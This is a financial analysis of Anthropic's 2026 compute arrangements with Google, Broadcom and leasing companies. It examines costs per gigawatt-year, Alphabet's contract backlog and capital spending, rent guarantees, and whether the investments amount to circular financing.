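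Anthropic owns little of this equipment. It leases the first batch, more than 1 gigawatt, from AI XPV Platform, a company funded by debt. Epoch AI reports that the lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, and that around $24 billion of the $34.5 billion should be paid out by summer 2027. UA.News reports that on 26 October banks and the investment firm Blackstone announced $63 billion for another new company, which will buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic from 2027.

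The first batch may be part of the October 2025 order, because both are a little over a gigawatt and began to arrive in 2026. But the October announcement mentioned only Google Cloud, and no public source seems to connect the two.

Epoch AI identifies five sites where developers are building for this programme. Fluidstack leases the finished buildings from the developers, and Anthropic leases the space from Fluidstack.

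| Site | Developer | Power for computers | Construction debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion |
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion |

Together they have room for 1.43 gigawatts of computers, enough for the first batch and some of the next. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* places the data centres for the leased TPUs in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. Google has promised to cover part of the rent if Fluidstack can't pay.

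Leasing buildings directly avoids the cloud provider's profit margin. 22V Research (2026) expects chips from Broadcom to make up more than 70% of Anthropic's computing by the end of the decade, and thinks that renting buildings directly could raise Anthropic's profit margins. But Anthropic also takes on work and risk that Google would otherwise carry. If a building is late, Anthropic has nowhere to install the chips. Some of the power and building contracts run for 20 years, compared with five for the chips, so Anthropic will have to refill the same sites several times or pay for empty space. At some planned sites it will also pay for the natural gas that generates the electricity, with no limit on the price.

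### What a gigawatt costs for a year

Spending $200 billion over five years on 5 gigawatts works out to $8 billion per gigawatt-year (one gigawatt of capacity used for one year). This figure assumes that all 5 gigawatts run from the first day, but data centres open in stages.

If capacity grew steadily and reached 5 gigawatts after two years, Anthropic would get 20 gigawatt-years instead of 25, at $10 billion each. If one gigawatt opened at the start of each year, it would get 15, at $13.3 billion each. Steady growth over the whole five years would give only 12.5, at $16 billion each, which is twice the $8 billion it would pay if all 5 gigawatts were available from the start. The total spending and final capacity would be the same in every case.

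Building costs give a rough lower limit. In October 2025, industry estimates put a 1-gigawatt data centre at about $50 billion, including $35 billion for chips, according to Mediafax's *Google și Anthropic, un acord privind serviciile cloud*. Anthropic's own projects are in line with these estimates. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for slightly more than a gigawatt of TPUs, and the construction debt at the five sites averages $10.6 billion per gigawatt. The debt excludes the developers' own money, so the buildings cost somewhat more.

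If the chips last five years and the building 15, a gigawatt of capacity bought for $50 billion costs its owner about $8 billion a year before electricity, interest and staff. Google would make no profit at a price of $8 billion per gigawatt-year. This also suggests that the $200 billion, if it was the price of 5 gigawatts, allowed for a gradual start. But Google may pay less than this estimate for chips it designs itself, and it could keep using them after five years.

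Rental contracts show market prices. Nscale is to receive $45 billion over six years for about 460 megawatts of Nvidia's newest chips, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude*. Forkast reports a smaller deal in Norway, where Volta Infra will provide 133 megawatts for $10 billion over six years. 22V Research estimates that renting a building with power but no computers costs about $2 billion per gigawatt per year.

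| What the money buys | Terms | Cost per gigawatt-year |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips from Nscale | $45 billion, 6 years, 0.46 GW | $16.3 billion |
| Nvidia chips in Norway | $10 billion, 6 years, 0.133 GW | $12.5 billion |
| Reported Google deal, all running from the start | $200 billion, 5 years, 5 GW | $8.0 billion |
| Leased TPUs without a building | $125.2 billion, 5 years, probably 3.5 GW | $7.2 billion |
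| Building with power, no chips | 22V Research's estimate | $2.0 billion |

The row for leased TPUs is right only if the $125.2 billion Broadcom lease covers the 3.5 gigawatts due from 2027, which is likely but unconfirmed. If it does, chips and a building together cost about $9.2 billion per gigawatt-year. Electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour would add about $0.5 billion, so although companies measure capacity in gigawatts, power is a small part of its cost. The total, which excludes interest and staff, is around 40% less than Nscale charges. Some of that gap is Nscale's profit for running everything, and a gigawatt of TPUs may not do the same amount of work as a gigawatt of Nvidia chips. Still, it is reasonable evidence that TPUs are cheaper for Anthropic.

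A full cloud service could believably cost $10 billion to $16 billion per gigawatt-year, so $200 billion is a plausible price for 5 gigawatts. But if 3.5 of those gigawatts come through Broadcom, Anthropic rents them from leasing companies, and Google's cloud supplies only 1.5. Paying $200 billion for 1.5 gigawatts over five years would work out to $26.7 billion per gigawatt-year, far above any rent in the table. Including the whole October gigawatt lowers this to $16 billion, which is still as much as Nscale charges for Nvidia chips.

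This makes it harder to explain the reported figure as only what Anthropic expected to pay Google for the capacity announced by April. The source may have included some of Broadcom's hardware, or the further TPU capacity that suppliers will deliver from 2028. Or the 5 gigawatts may have been in addition to Broadcom's 3.5 after all.

The same division gives a misleadingly low figure for Amazon. Anthropic must pay Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts, or $2.2 billion per gigawatt-year. That would barely cover renting the buildings, let alone the chips. The figure is low because $110 billion is only a minimum, and Anthropic will pay more if it uses all 5 gigawatts. Google's $121.3 billion minimum, spread over 5 gigawatts and a little more than seven years, gives $3.3 billion per gigawatt-year, less than half the cost of leasing the TPUs alone. If Google's cloud supplied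 all 5 gigawatts and Anthropic used them throughout, the bill would almost certainly be far above the minimum.

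## The commitment in Google's order backlog

For Google, the minimum that Anthropic owes is revenue it has contracted but not yet earned. Google's backlog is the total of such revenue, and much of the coverage in May put Anthropic's share at more than 40%. Whether that figure is right depends on what Alphabet counts in the backlog and when.

### What Alphabet counts

Alphabet's backlog consists of "remaining performance obligations," the accounting term for commitments in customer contracts that a company has not yet recorded as revenue. According to Alphabet's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025, the total excludes cancellable contracts and those with an original expected term of a year or less.

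Google has collected very little of the backlog so far. At the end of 2025, the backlog was $242.8 billion, while customers had paid or owed $8.6 billion in advance across all of Alphabet's businesses.

The backlog is also a poor measure of demand, because it excludes spending beyond what customers have committed to. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, said that existing cloud customers were exceeding their commitments by more than 50%. If Anthropic exceeded its $121.3 billion minimum by 50%, it would spend about $182 billion, close to the $200 billion reported in May. A contract this large may not follow the average, but the comparison makes it more plausible that the reported figure was expected spending.

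### One contract, from signing to revenue

If a customer signs a five-year contract with a minimum of $10 billion, Google adds $10 billion to its backlog that day but records no revenue and receives no cash. It then has to build the data centre with its own money.

If the customer pays $500 million in advance, Google records the payment as a liability called deferred revenue because it still owes the service. The backlog stays at $10 billion because Alphabet counts deferred revenue as part of it.

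Once the servers are running, the customer uses $1.5 billion of computing in the first year, so Google records that amount as revenue and the backlog falls to $8.5 billion. If the data centre opens late, Google records the revenue later. If the customer ends up spending $13 billion, Google gets $3 billion of revenue that was never in the backlog. If the customer uses only $8 billion, it still owes the other $2 billion, but Google can collect it only if the customer has the money.

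Google also sells complete TPU systems, which customers install in their own data centres. It records revenue from a system when the customer takes control of it, not gradually over years of use, so one big shipment can raise a single quarter's revenue. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Sundar Pichai said that trading firms and some leading AI labs wanted TPUs on their own premises, and that the extra volume gave Google economies of scale.

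Google delivered the first systems in the second quarter of 2026. Some buyers can sell theirs back at a preset, discounted price, which could require Google to take back up to $6.6 billion of equipment, according to El Espectador's *Alphabet alerta sobre riesgos de la IA mientras aumentan sus compromisos financieros*. Alphabet says these customers have no incentive to sell the equipment back.

### How fast the backlog has grown

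Google Cloud's backlog was $106 billion in mid-2025, according to Fierce Network's *Google Cloud surges, but Alphabet’s AI capex problem grows* (2026). It had reached $155 billion by the end of September 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Cloud, Gemini power Alphabet earnings as ‘AI now driving real business’* (2025). It nearly doubled in the first three months of 2026.

| Quarter of 2026 | Backlog at the end | Rise during the quarter | Cloud revenue | Cloud operating income |
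|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $462 billion | About $219 billion | $20.0 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Second | $513.9 billion | $52 billion | $24.8 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Third | $560.8 billion | $47 billion | $30.7 billion | $11.1 billion |

The first-quarter rise is approximate because the year-end figure covers all of Alphabet, not just Google Cloud. The difference is small. In September, Alphabet's backlog was $567.7 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*), about $7 billion more than Google Cloud's.

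In both April and July, Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, expected just over half of the backlog to become revenue within 24 months. Half of June's total is about $257 billion, or $32 billion a quarter over two years. That is slightly more than Cloud's revenue in the third quarter, so the contracts signed by June could keep the division's revenue at its present level for that period if Google delivers on time.

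More than a third of the backlog's increase in the September quarter came from a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI. Alphabet set up Crux AI as a joint venture with Blackstone and holds a minority stake in it.

### Anthropic's share

The 40% claim uses Google's backlog on 31 March, which could include the Anthropic deal even though the companies announced it in April. A contract enters the backlog when the parties sign it, and Google and Anthropic signed theirs in March.

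The second quarter's figures suggest that at least part of Anthropic's commitment was already in the backlog at the end of the first quarter. New contracts add to the backlog, and revenue earned under old ones comes off it. In the second quarter the backlog rose by $52 billion and Cloud recorded $24.8 billion of revenue, so customers can have added at most about $77 billion of new commitments, unless Google also lost or reduced some older contracts. That is too little to include a $200 billion deal, or even the $111.1 billion minimum in the September draft of Anthropic's prospectus. The same calculation for the first quarter gives a maximum of $239 billion.

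The size of the commitment is a bigger problem for the claim. Alphabet's backlog counts what customers have committed to pay, so if the $200 billion was what Anthropic expected to spend, the backlog should include only the minimum it committed to pay.

| Anthropic's commitment | Backlog | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion, reported in May | $462 billion, end of March | 43% |
| $111.1 billion, September draft | $462 billion, end of March | 24% |
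| $111.1 billion, September draft | $560.8 billion, end of September | 20% |
| $121.3 billion, November filing | $560.8 billion, end of September | 22% |

The 22% is probably a little high. The November minimum may include increases the companies agreed to in October, after the date of the backlog figure. Anthropic had also been using Google's services under the contract since April, and the backlog no longer included what it had used.

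A $200 billion commitment would have made up at least 84% of what customers added to the backlog in the first quarter. Ashkenazi attributed that quarter's rise to demand for Google's AI products for businesses and to "the inclusion of TPU hardware sales". She also said that most of the backlog came from typical cloud contracts, and in July Alphabet (2026) added that these came from a broad mix of customers. This fits a share of 20% or 25% better than 43%, but doesn't rule out 43%, because Alphabet might regard Anthropic's contract as typical.

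The hardware sales could make the backlog more dependent on Anthropic than the size of its own contract suggests. If Google sold TPU systems to a company that leased them to Anthropic, that company would be the customer in Google's accounts, but Anthropic's rent would pay for the chips. Broadcom supplies the systems that Anthropic is known to lease, and it is unclear how much of that money reaches Google.

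Anthropic's later TPU purchases probably add little to the backlog, because they have no fixed price and don't start until 2028, while Alphabet expects the vast majority of revenue from its existing hardware agreements in 2027.

Based on the published terms, Anthropic accounts for between a fifth and a quarter of the backlog. The 40% figure probably comes from dividing a spending forecast by a total of firm commitments. It could still be close to right if Google's hardware sales include a lot of equipment meant for Anthropic.

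### Relying on one large customer

Even a fifth of the backlog is a large share for one young company. Google's rivals have similarly large customers. Amazon's cloud backlog rose by 49% in the first quarter, to $364 billion, and OpenAI increased its commitment there by $100 billion, according to The Decoder. If Amazon counted that whole increase in the quarter, OpenAI accounted for more than four-fifths of the rise.

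A large minimum lets Google order chips and secure electricity years ahead, knowing that a customer has promised to pay. While capacity is short, Google could also rent any computers Anthropic doesn't use to someone else or run its own Gemini models on them. Pichai said in April that Cloud's revenue would have been higher if Google had been able to meet demand, and the company was still short of supply in July.

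Weaker demand for AI could end the capacity shortage and Anthropic's ability to pay at the same time. Google would then have spare capacity that nobody else wanted. Alphabet generally doesn't ask customers for collateral, so it might have little to seize if Anthropic defaulted.

Alphabet also warns that if it has to write down an investment in a customer because the investment has lost value, it may have to reduce the obligations it counts from that customer. Google owns part of Anthropic, so a collapse in Anthropic's value could shrink the backlog before Anthropic missed a payment. Such a collapse was unlikely in November 2026, when the stock market valued Anthropic at around $2 trillion.

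Oracle is the usual cautionary example. Its shares had fallen 45% by May 2026 after it announced its $300 billion contract with OpenAI, so the contract clearly did not reassure investors for long. But it is unclear how much of the decline was due to the contract, since a share price also reflects debt, interest rates and the mood about AI in general.

Google is in a stronger position than Oracle. Its contract with Anthropic is much smaller if the minimum is the right measure, and Alphabet is a far larger company, with $63.4 billion of revenue from its search business in the third quarter. Google also designs its own chips, which The Decoder says earn higher margins than renting out expensive Nvidia servers. If Anthropic failed, Google would probably lose a great deal of money without being in danger.

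Alphabet's investors have nevertheless begun to worry about the cost of growth. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reported that the shares fell more than 11% in after-hours trading on 28 October, although Cloud's revenue had doubled in a year. Slower growth in search advertising and Alphabet's heavy spending both contributed to the fall.

### What Google has to spend first

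Alphabet began 2026 expecting $175 billion to $185 billion of capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lasting assets such as buildings and servers. It raised the range in April and again in July, when the range became $195 billion to $205 billion. Analysts had expected $187.8 billion before the July increase, according to S&P Global (2026). About 60% of the spending goes on servers and the rest on data centres and networking equipment.

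Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter for the first time since it went public more than two decades ago, according to Financial Express' *Google earnings fine print* (2026). Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital expenditure.

| Quarter of 2026 | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $45.8 billion | $35.7 billion | $10.1 billion |
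| Second | $39.1 billion | $44.9 billion | −$5.9 billion |
| Third | About $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |

The first three quarters add up to $132 billion, so Alphabet would need to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth to reach its range. It expects a significant increase in 2027 but has put off giving a number. Gerut mentions $300 billion, which is probably an outside forecast.

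Google pays for servers when it buys them but spreads their cost over about six years in its profit figures, so Google Cloud can report record profits while the company runs short of free cash. Most of the cost of equipment that arrived in 2026 will reduce profits in later years, even if customers stop paying.

Alphabet has covered the gap by selling shares and borrowing. In June it announced that it had raised $84.8 billion from share sales, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, and in the third quarter it borrowed $28.7 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). Analysts polled by Fiscal.ai expected free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter ending in September 2027. Alphabet can afford this for some time. It held $265.1 billion of cash and securities at the end of September, although $75.2 billion of that was SpaceX stock that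 it could not freely sell in the short term.

Only part of Alphabet's spending is for Anthropic, since the same data centres serve Search, Gemini and thousands of cloud customers. At the industry estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, 5 gigawatts would cost about $250 billion, more than Alphabet's budget for 2026. If 3.5 of those gigawatts come through Broadcom and leasing companies, Google would have to build only 1.5, for around $75 billion.

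Google has also signed contracts for future purchases, which it reports separately from its capital expenditure budget. These totalled $811 billion at the end of June, nearly $500 billion more than three months earlier, according to Investor.bg's *Ангажиментите на Alphabet за бъдещи разходи растат до 811 млрд. долара* (2026). Rijo reports that they had reached $924.4 billion by September, and that Alphabet had signed another $130.5 billion of leases that had not yet started. The purchases include chips, electricity and video licences, so they are not all for cloud customers. Still, Alphabet's commitments to its suppliers are far larger than its customers' commitments to it.

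Google planned to rent more capacity from other companies in the third quarter because its own data centres were not ready fast enough. Renting let it serve customers sooner but cost more than using its own equipment. Alphabet warned that margins would fall modestly, though Cloud's operating margin rose to 36.2%.

### Guaranteeing other companies' rent

Google also helps get data centres built without paying for them. A developer usually borrows most of the cost of a data centre and repays the loan from the rent. Lenders hesitate if the tenant is a young company that might not last 10 or 15 years. Google can make it easier for the developer to borrow by promising to pay the rent if the tenant doesn't. In return, Google gets another place to put its chips. *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) describes these guarantees as a way for Google to sell TPUs in competition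 with Nvidia.

At the Fluidstack sites, Anthropic's rent passes through Fluidstack to the developer, which uses it to repay its lenders. If Anthropic stopped paying, Fluidstack might be unable to pay its own rent, in which case Google would have to cover the part it had guaranteed. Google would owe nothing if Fluidstack kept paying rent, for example by finding another tenant. Google might also have to pay if Fluidstack failed for other reasons, even if Anthropic had paid every bill.

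In July 2026 Google disclosed that its lease guarantees could cost it up to $44 billion, compared with $6.5 billion at the end of September 2025. Google would pay the full amount only if all the tenants defaulted and nobody else took over the buildings, so the likely cost is much lower.

Little of this appears in Alphabet's accounts at first. For similar guarantees on power projects, Alphabet records a liability for the estimated value of the guarantee. It adds a liability for the payment only when it thinks it will probably have to pay and can estimate how much. It probably treats the lease guarantees similarly.

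Alphabet's wider total of guarantees and similar promises reached $98.5 billion at the end of September, about $23 billion more than in June, according to El Espectador. The total includes the leases, the possible TPU buy-backs, and $16.2 billion of energy-related guarantees, mostly for electrical equipment that Google's partners are buying.

These guarantees increase Google's exposure to Anthropic, and the backlog doesn't show that increase. If Anthropic ran out of money, Google could lose expected revenue and have to start paying rent on Anthropic's buildings in the same month.

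## Whether the deal is circular financing

Google guarantees rent on data centres that Anthropic uses and has invested billions of dollars of cash in Anthropic, which has promised to spend far more with Google. Critics call such arrangements circular financing because some of the money may return to the company it came from. Nvidia and Microsoft faced the same criticism when they invested in Anthropic in November 2025 and it agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Semafor's *Anthropic agreement with Nvidia and Microsoft raises AI ‘circularity’ concerns* (2025) described the companies as "essentially funding their own customers".

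### Three ways to fund a customer

Suppose a chipmaker buys $1 billion of shares in an AI company, which spends the money on salaries and other firms' chips. This is an ordinary investment. The chipmaker gains if the shares rise, but it makes no extra sales.

If the chipmaker instead lends the company $1 billion to buy its chips, that is vendor financing, which is money or credit a supplier provides to help a customer buy the supplier's goods. Carmakers do this when they lend to drivers, who repay the loans from their wages. A supplier can also help without lending by promising to cover part of a bank's losses if the customer stops paying, which Epoch AI calls vendor-supported financing.

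In circular financing, a supplier's investment in a customer returns to the supplier as sales. In the purest case, a chipmaker invests $1 billion in a customer, the customer spends all of it on the chipmaker's products, and the chipmaker reports $1 billion of sales. Since the cash was the chipmaker's own, it has in effect exchanged chips for shares. The sale shows that the chipmaker believes in the customer, but not that anyone else wants the customer's products.

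Some people use "circular" more loosely. The Straits Times' *Google’s backstops underpin $45 billion chip deal for Anthropic* describes circularity as companies propping each other up, so that one company's setback can spread to its partners. That danger can exist even when the sales reflect real demand.

The usual precedent is the telecoms boom around 2000, when equipment makers lent heavily to phone and internet companies so that those companies could keep buying their equipment. Nigel Green, who runs the financial advisory firm deVere Group, recalled in IT-Online's *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO puts AI’s circular money machine on trial* (2026) that sales and share prices soared until the buyers ran out of money. The suppliers had shipped real equipment, but they could collect on their loans only if the borrowers found enough paying users for the new networks. Green says investors lost fortunes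 even though the technology changed the world.

Michael Burry, an investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, sees the same pattern in Anthropic's prospectus, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Flags Complex Circular Financing Webs With Anthropic's Compute Liabilities*. Lending to customers became ruinous when the customers' own income fell short, so the comparison is useful mainly as a reason to check how much money Anthropic receives from people who aren't also its suppliers.

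### What Google has invested

Google bought about $10.0 billion of Anthropic's non-voting preferred shares under an agreement signed in March 2026, according to Zinner. It also promised up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. In addition, Google received an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares alongside the public offering.

According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*, the $20 billion would be in convertible notes, loans that can turn into shares of the borrower. To draw the money, Anthropic has to meet targets for its revenue over the previous 12 months and conditions under certain compute agreements with other companies. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the targets, but they are blacked out in the published contract. If Anthropic missed them, Google could delay payment. Anthropic had drawn none of the money by the end of June.

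The agreement also caps Google's stake at 14.99%, though Google can waive the cap. Any notes that Google can't convert because of the cap remain interest-free loans.

The option doesn't add to the total. Every dollar of shares that Google buys under it reduces the $20 billion facility by a dollar, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026).

Google used the whole option in November. It was one of seven suppliers that agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares immediately after the listing, at the same price as the public. Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft $1 billion each, and an affiliate of the chip manufacturer TSMC $500 million, according to Infobae's *Siete proveedores de Anthropic comprarán USD 26.000 millones de sus acciones* (2026). At the final price of $83, Google's $10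 billion buys about 120 million shares. Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia e Alphabet, impegni da 20 miliardi USD per Anthropic* says this should not be counted as new money, since it fulfils part of the March agreement.

The prospectus therefore describes at most $30 billion, while the April announcement promised $40 billion, with $10 billion at once and $30 billion later. Adding the $10 billion option to the other two sums also gives $40 billion, but that would count the same money twice.

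Google had probably already invested another $10 billion by the time the prospectus appeared. Burry calculates that Amazon and Google had supplied about $41 billion of the money Anthropic had raised. Amazon's share was $18 billion, according to EconoTimes' account of Amazon's quarterly report, which leaves about $23 billion for Google. Google's earlier investments of about $3 billion and the March purchase account for about $13 billion of that, leaving about $10 billion.

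The contract also suggests that the original facility was larger. It lets Google tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). An extra $10 billion share purchase would have reduced that to the $20 billion in the prospectus, just as the November purchase later reduced it further. Google may have made the extra purchase in May, when a funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, but no public source appears to confirm this.

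| Google's money | Amount | Status after the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier investments | About $3 billion | Paid |
| Preferred shares under the March agreement | About $10 billion | Paid |
| Further investment implied by Burry's total | About $10 billion | Probably paid |
| Shares bought alongside the public offering | $10 billion | Due immediately after the listing |
| What remains of the convertible notes | Up to $10 billion | Available until December 2030, with conditions |

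Without the earlier investments, the total is $40 billion, as announced in April.

### Whether the money comes back to Google

The case for calling the deal circular is that Google funds Anthropic and Anthropic uses the money to buy from Google, so the resulting sales are poor evidence of real demand.

Google funds Anthropic, but it is one investor among many. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the time it published its prospectus, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Google probably provided $23 billion of that, or about 16%. The public offering then raised $81.3 billion, mostly for Anthropic, at the same price that Google and the other suppliers paid.

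It is harder to show that the money returns to Google. No published term requires Anthropic to spend the proceeds from the share sales on Google's products. The convertible notes are closer to vendor financing, because Google ties part of its funding to Anthropic's lease obligations or to the installation of equipment, according to UA.News.

Most of Google's investment can't have returned to Google by the middle of 2026. Anthropic spent less on computing from all its suppliers in the first half of the year than Google paid for its preferred shares in March. But Anthropic could still use the money to pay later bills from Google. Even if Anthropic kept the money in a separate account, it could spend more of its other cash with Google, so tracing individual dollars would reveal little about whether the deal is circular. Comparing the size of Google's investment with Anthropic's bills from Google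 is more useful.

| What Anthropic pays for | Amount | Share covered by $30 billion | Share covered by $40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google minimum, November filing | $121.3 billion | 25% | 33% |
| Commitment reported in May | $200 billion | 15% | 20% |
| Minimum plus all later TPU purchases | $246.3–271.3 billion | 11–12% | 15–16% |

The $30 billion is what Google has probably invested under the 2026 agreement, including the November purchase. The $40 billion also includes the notes that Anthropic can still request. The last row overstates what Google will receive, because other suppliers will provide some of the later TPU capacity. Even if Anthropic drew the full $40 billion and spent it all at Google, it would need money from other sources for at least two-thirds of the minimum.

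The comparison considers only dealings between the two companies, but money can also return through other companies. Green describes a loop in which Nvidia invests in SpaceX, SpaceX borrows to buy Nvidia's chips, and Anthropic rents them. Google has links to this loop too. Alphabet owns SpaceX shares, and Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for computing from October 2026, according to The Straits Times.

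The suppliers' $26 billion purchase in November equals less than 3% of Anthropic's total commitments for computing and infrastructure, as Infobae points out. Anthropic will owe most of the rest either to companies that have invested little or nothing in it or to investors that put in far less than they will be owed.

### Whether the sales show real demand

The best evidence against the charge of circular financing is Anthropic's revenue from customers. It totaled $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, which is probably about as much as Google has invested in the company in total. About $17 billion of that revenue came in the third quarter, slightly more than the average annual minimum under the Google deal.

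Some of this revenue reaches Anthropic through Google's and Amazon's marketplaces, but the cloud companies are mostly passing on money from businesses that use Claude. Some of those businesses are probably start-ups that also depend on investors' money. Even so, this revenue comes from a much broader base than money from a few suppliers would.

Customer demand had also consistently exceeded Anthropic's available compute, according to Downing. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.3 billion, so Anthropic wasn't attracting demand by selling Claude for less than it cost to run.

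Critics can make a better argument from the same figures, though. Because most of Anthropic's computing goes to research and development, its orders for TPUs depend heavily on how much it chooses to spend on future models, and a company with plenty of investors' money can spend more. Present revenue shows that people want Claude now, but not that they will want enough of it in 2030 to justify the capacity Anthropic has ordered.

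Google's support may also matter more than its share of the money suggests. Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic's anchor investors?* explains that large share purchases agreed before a listing can reassure other buyers. If outsiders invested partly because Google and Nvidia had done so, their money is weaker evidence of independent confidence. But Anthropic had $112.4 billion of cash at the end of June. Without Google's 2026 investments, it would still have had more than $90 billion, enough to buy the same computing that year.

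Google's other good reason to invest was to make money on the shares. Alphabet was expected to own about 1.79 billion Anthropic shares after the listing, worth $149 billion at the offer price, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet Shares Spike Nearly 5% After Opening Bell*. That is about four and a half times what Alphabet had probably paid.

Google bought its preferred shares in Anthropic at a valuation of $350 billion, the same as in February's funding round. By May, other investors were buying at a valuation of $965 billion. Google may have secured the lower price because it also offered scarce computing capacity. In that case, Anthropic paid for some of its access to TPUs with cheap shares, which is closer to a cost than a subsidy. Or the companies may simply have used the latest price available in March.

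The deal is circular in form, since Google both invests in Anthropic and sells to it. At its present size, though, the investment would cover less than half of Anthropic's promised spending. The charge of circular financing would be stronger if Anthropic's revenue stalled and Google kept investing so that Anthropic could pay its bills.

### Broadcom's notes

Broadcom is a harder case. The deal reported in May might include some of its hardware, since Semafor's *Anthropic needs a co-signer* described the $200 billion as money for chips from both Google and Broadcom.

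Broadcom agreed in March 2026 to accept up to $42 billion of convertible notes in place of cash rent. Anthropic can use the notes only for the quarterly fees that one of its subsidiaries owes Broadcom for leased equipment. Broadcom will not pay out any of the $42 billion in cash, Rijo reports.

If Anthropic owed $1 billion of rent, it could give Broadcom a $1 billion note and keep its cash. Broadcom would have supplied the hardware and received a promise of later payment. The note's normal interest rate is 9% a year, and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of collecting it. After five years, the debt would have grown to about $1.56 billion.

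The rate rises to 13% on notes issued while Anthropic is failing to meet certain revenue conditions, which would turn $1 billion into about $1.90 billion over the same period. Broadcom could also convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, according to UA.News, so $1 billion of debt would buy shares worth about $1.18 billion. Existing shareholders would then own a smaller part of the company just when its business was disappointing.

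This is vendor financing, and it would also be circular. Anthropic can't spend the credit anywhere else, so all of Broadcom's support returns to Broadcom as rent. If Broadcom then converted the notes, it would have exchanged the use of its hardware for shares. Rent paid this way would be poor evidence that customers wanted the computing, because no customer's money would have reached Broadcom.

So far, this is only a possibility. Anthropic did not expect to issue any of the notes before its listing, according to Reuters, and the offering left it with much more cash. The facility would cover about a third of the $125.2 billion Broadcom lease.

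The interest rate also suggests that Broadcom isn't subsidizing the sale. Outside lenders charged 8.5% for the riskiest part of an earlier loan for TPUs leased to Anthropic. That is slightly less than Broadcom's normal rate, and Broadcom also gets the right to convert the notes. So Anthropic has good reason to pay in cash while it can. But few outside lenders would offer it $42 billion, and it would be most tempted to use the notes when it was short of cash.

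The defaults that could make the remaining rent due early could also restrict Anthropic's use of the notes to pay it. Anthropic has had to deposit cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and may have to add more. The arrangement could help Anthropic through a period of slow growth, but it is much less useful in a crisis.

### Broadcom's guarantees

Broadcom has also made it easier for Anthropic to lease chips financed by third parties. The largest example is the $63 billion financing that Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone arranged in October 2026.

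Here the leasing company borrows from lenders to pay Broadcom for the hardware, and Anthropic's rent repays the debt. Broadcom doesn't have to contribute anything if Anthropic pays every bill. Broadcom is therefore not funding its own sales, and the arrangement isn't circular in the strict sense.

Broadcom still carries a large risk, with a maximum liability of about $43 billion. If Anthropic defaulted and the equipment sold for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom would pay the difference. Suppose $40 billion was outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion. The guaranteed level would be $29 billion, so Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose the other $11 billion.

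That is close to the $43.5 billion of senior debt, which is repaid first, reported in Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). The guarantee therefore seems to protect the senior lenders almost completely. The lenders of the remaining $19.5 billion or so rank below them and appear to rely mostly on Anthropic's rent and the resale value of the chips.

An earlier deal indicates how much such a guarantee is worth. Of the $34.5 billion that investors committed for Anthropic's first batch of leased TPUs, Broadcom supported $30 billion, with a maximum exposure of $29 billion. About $24 billion of the supported debt pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without support pays 8.5%. On the $24 billion, the difference comes to about $660 million a year. Epoch AI treats the difference as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's support, because the lower-rate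 debt also ranks higher for repayment.

The companies brought in outside lenders because Anthropic had no credit rating, Google did not want to strain its balance sheet further, and Broadcom did not want to tie up its own capital in the chips, according to The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*, which cites the Financial Times.

The loans are mixed evidence of demand. Lenders who can collect from Broadcom don't need to look closely at whether Anthropic will succeed, but lenders without that protection do. The unprotected lenders supplied 13% of the money in the earlier deal and, if the October guarantee covers only the senior debt, about 31% in the new one.

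### A false market or a shared risk

Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, presents the $63 billion as proof that capital is available to meet rapidly growing demand for computing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Partners With Wall Street Bigwigs To Forge $63B Deal*. Tan is promoting the deal, but there is a good argument for it. AI companies need expensive hardware years before they earn revenue from it, and Broadcom's support, like Google's rent guarantees, reassures their lenders. Broadcom understands the hardware better than most banks do and could take over a lease or help sell the machines. Its guarantee can lower the cost of a purchase that would make sense even without it.

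Competition is another reason for such arrangements. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson considers them necessary for Broadcom to compete with Nvidia, which also supports financing for some of its large customers. If he is right, Broadcom would have reason to offer a guarantee even if demand were strong, and suppliers might all take more risk than they would like because any that refused could lose the order. Campbell and Pau's *Inside Broadcom’s Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips* described the earlier guarantee as a risky way to compete.

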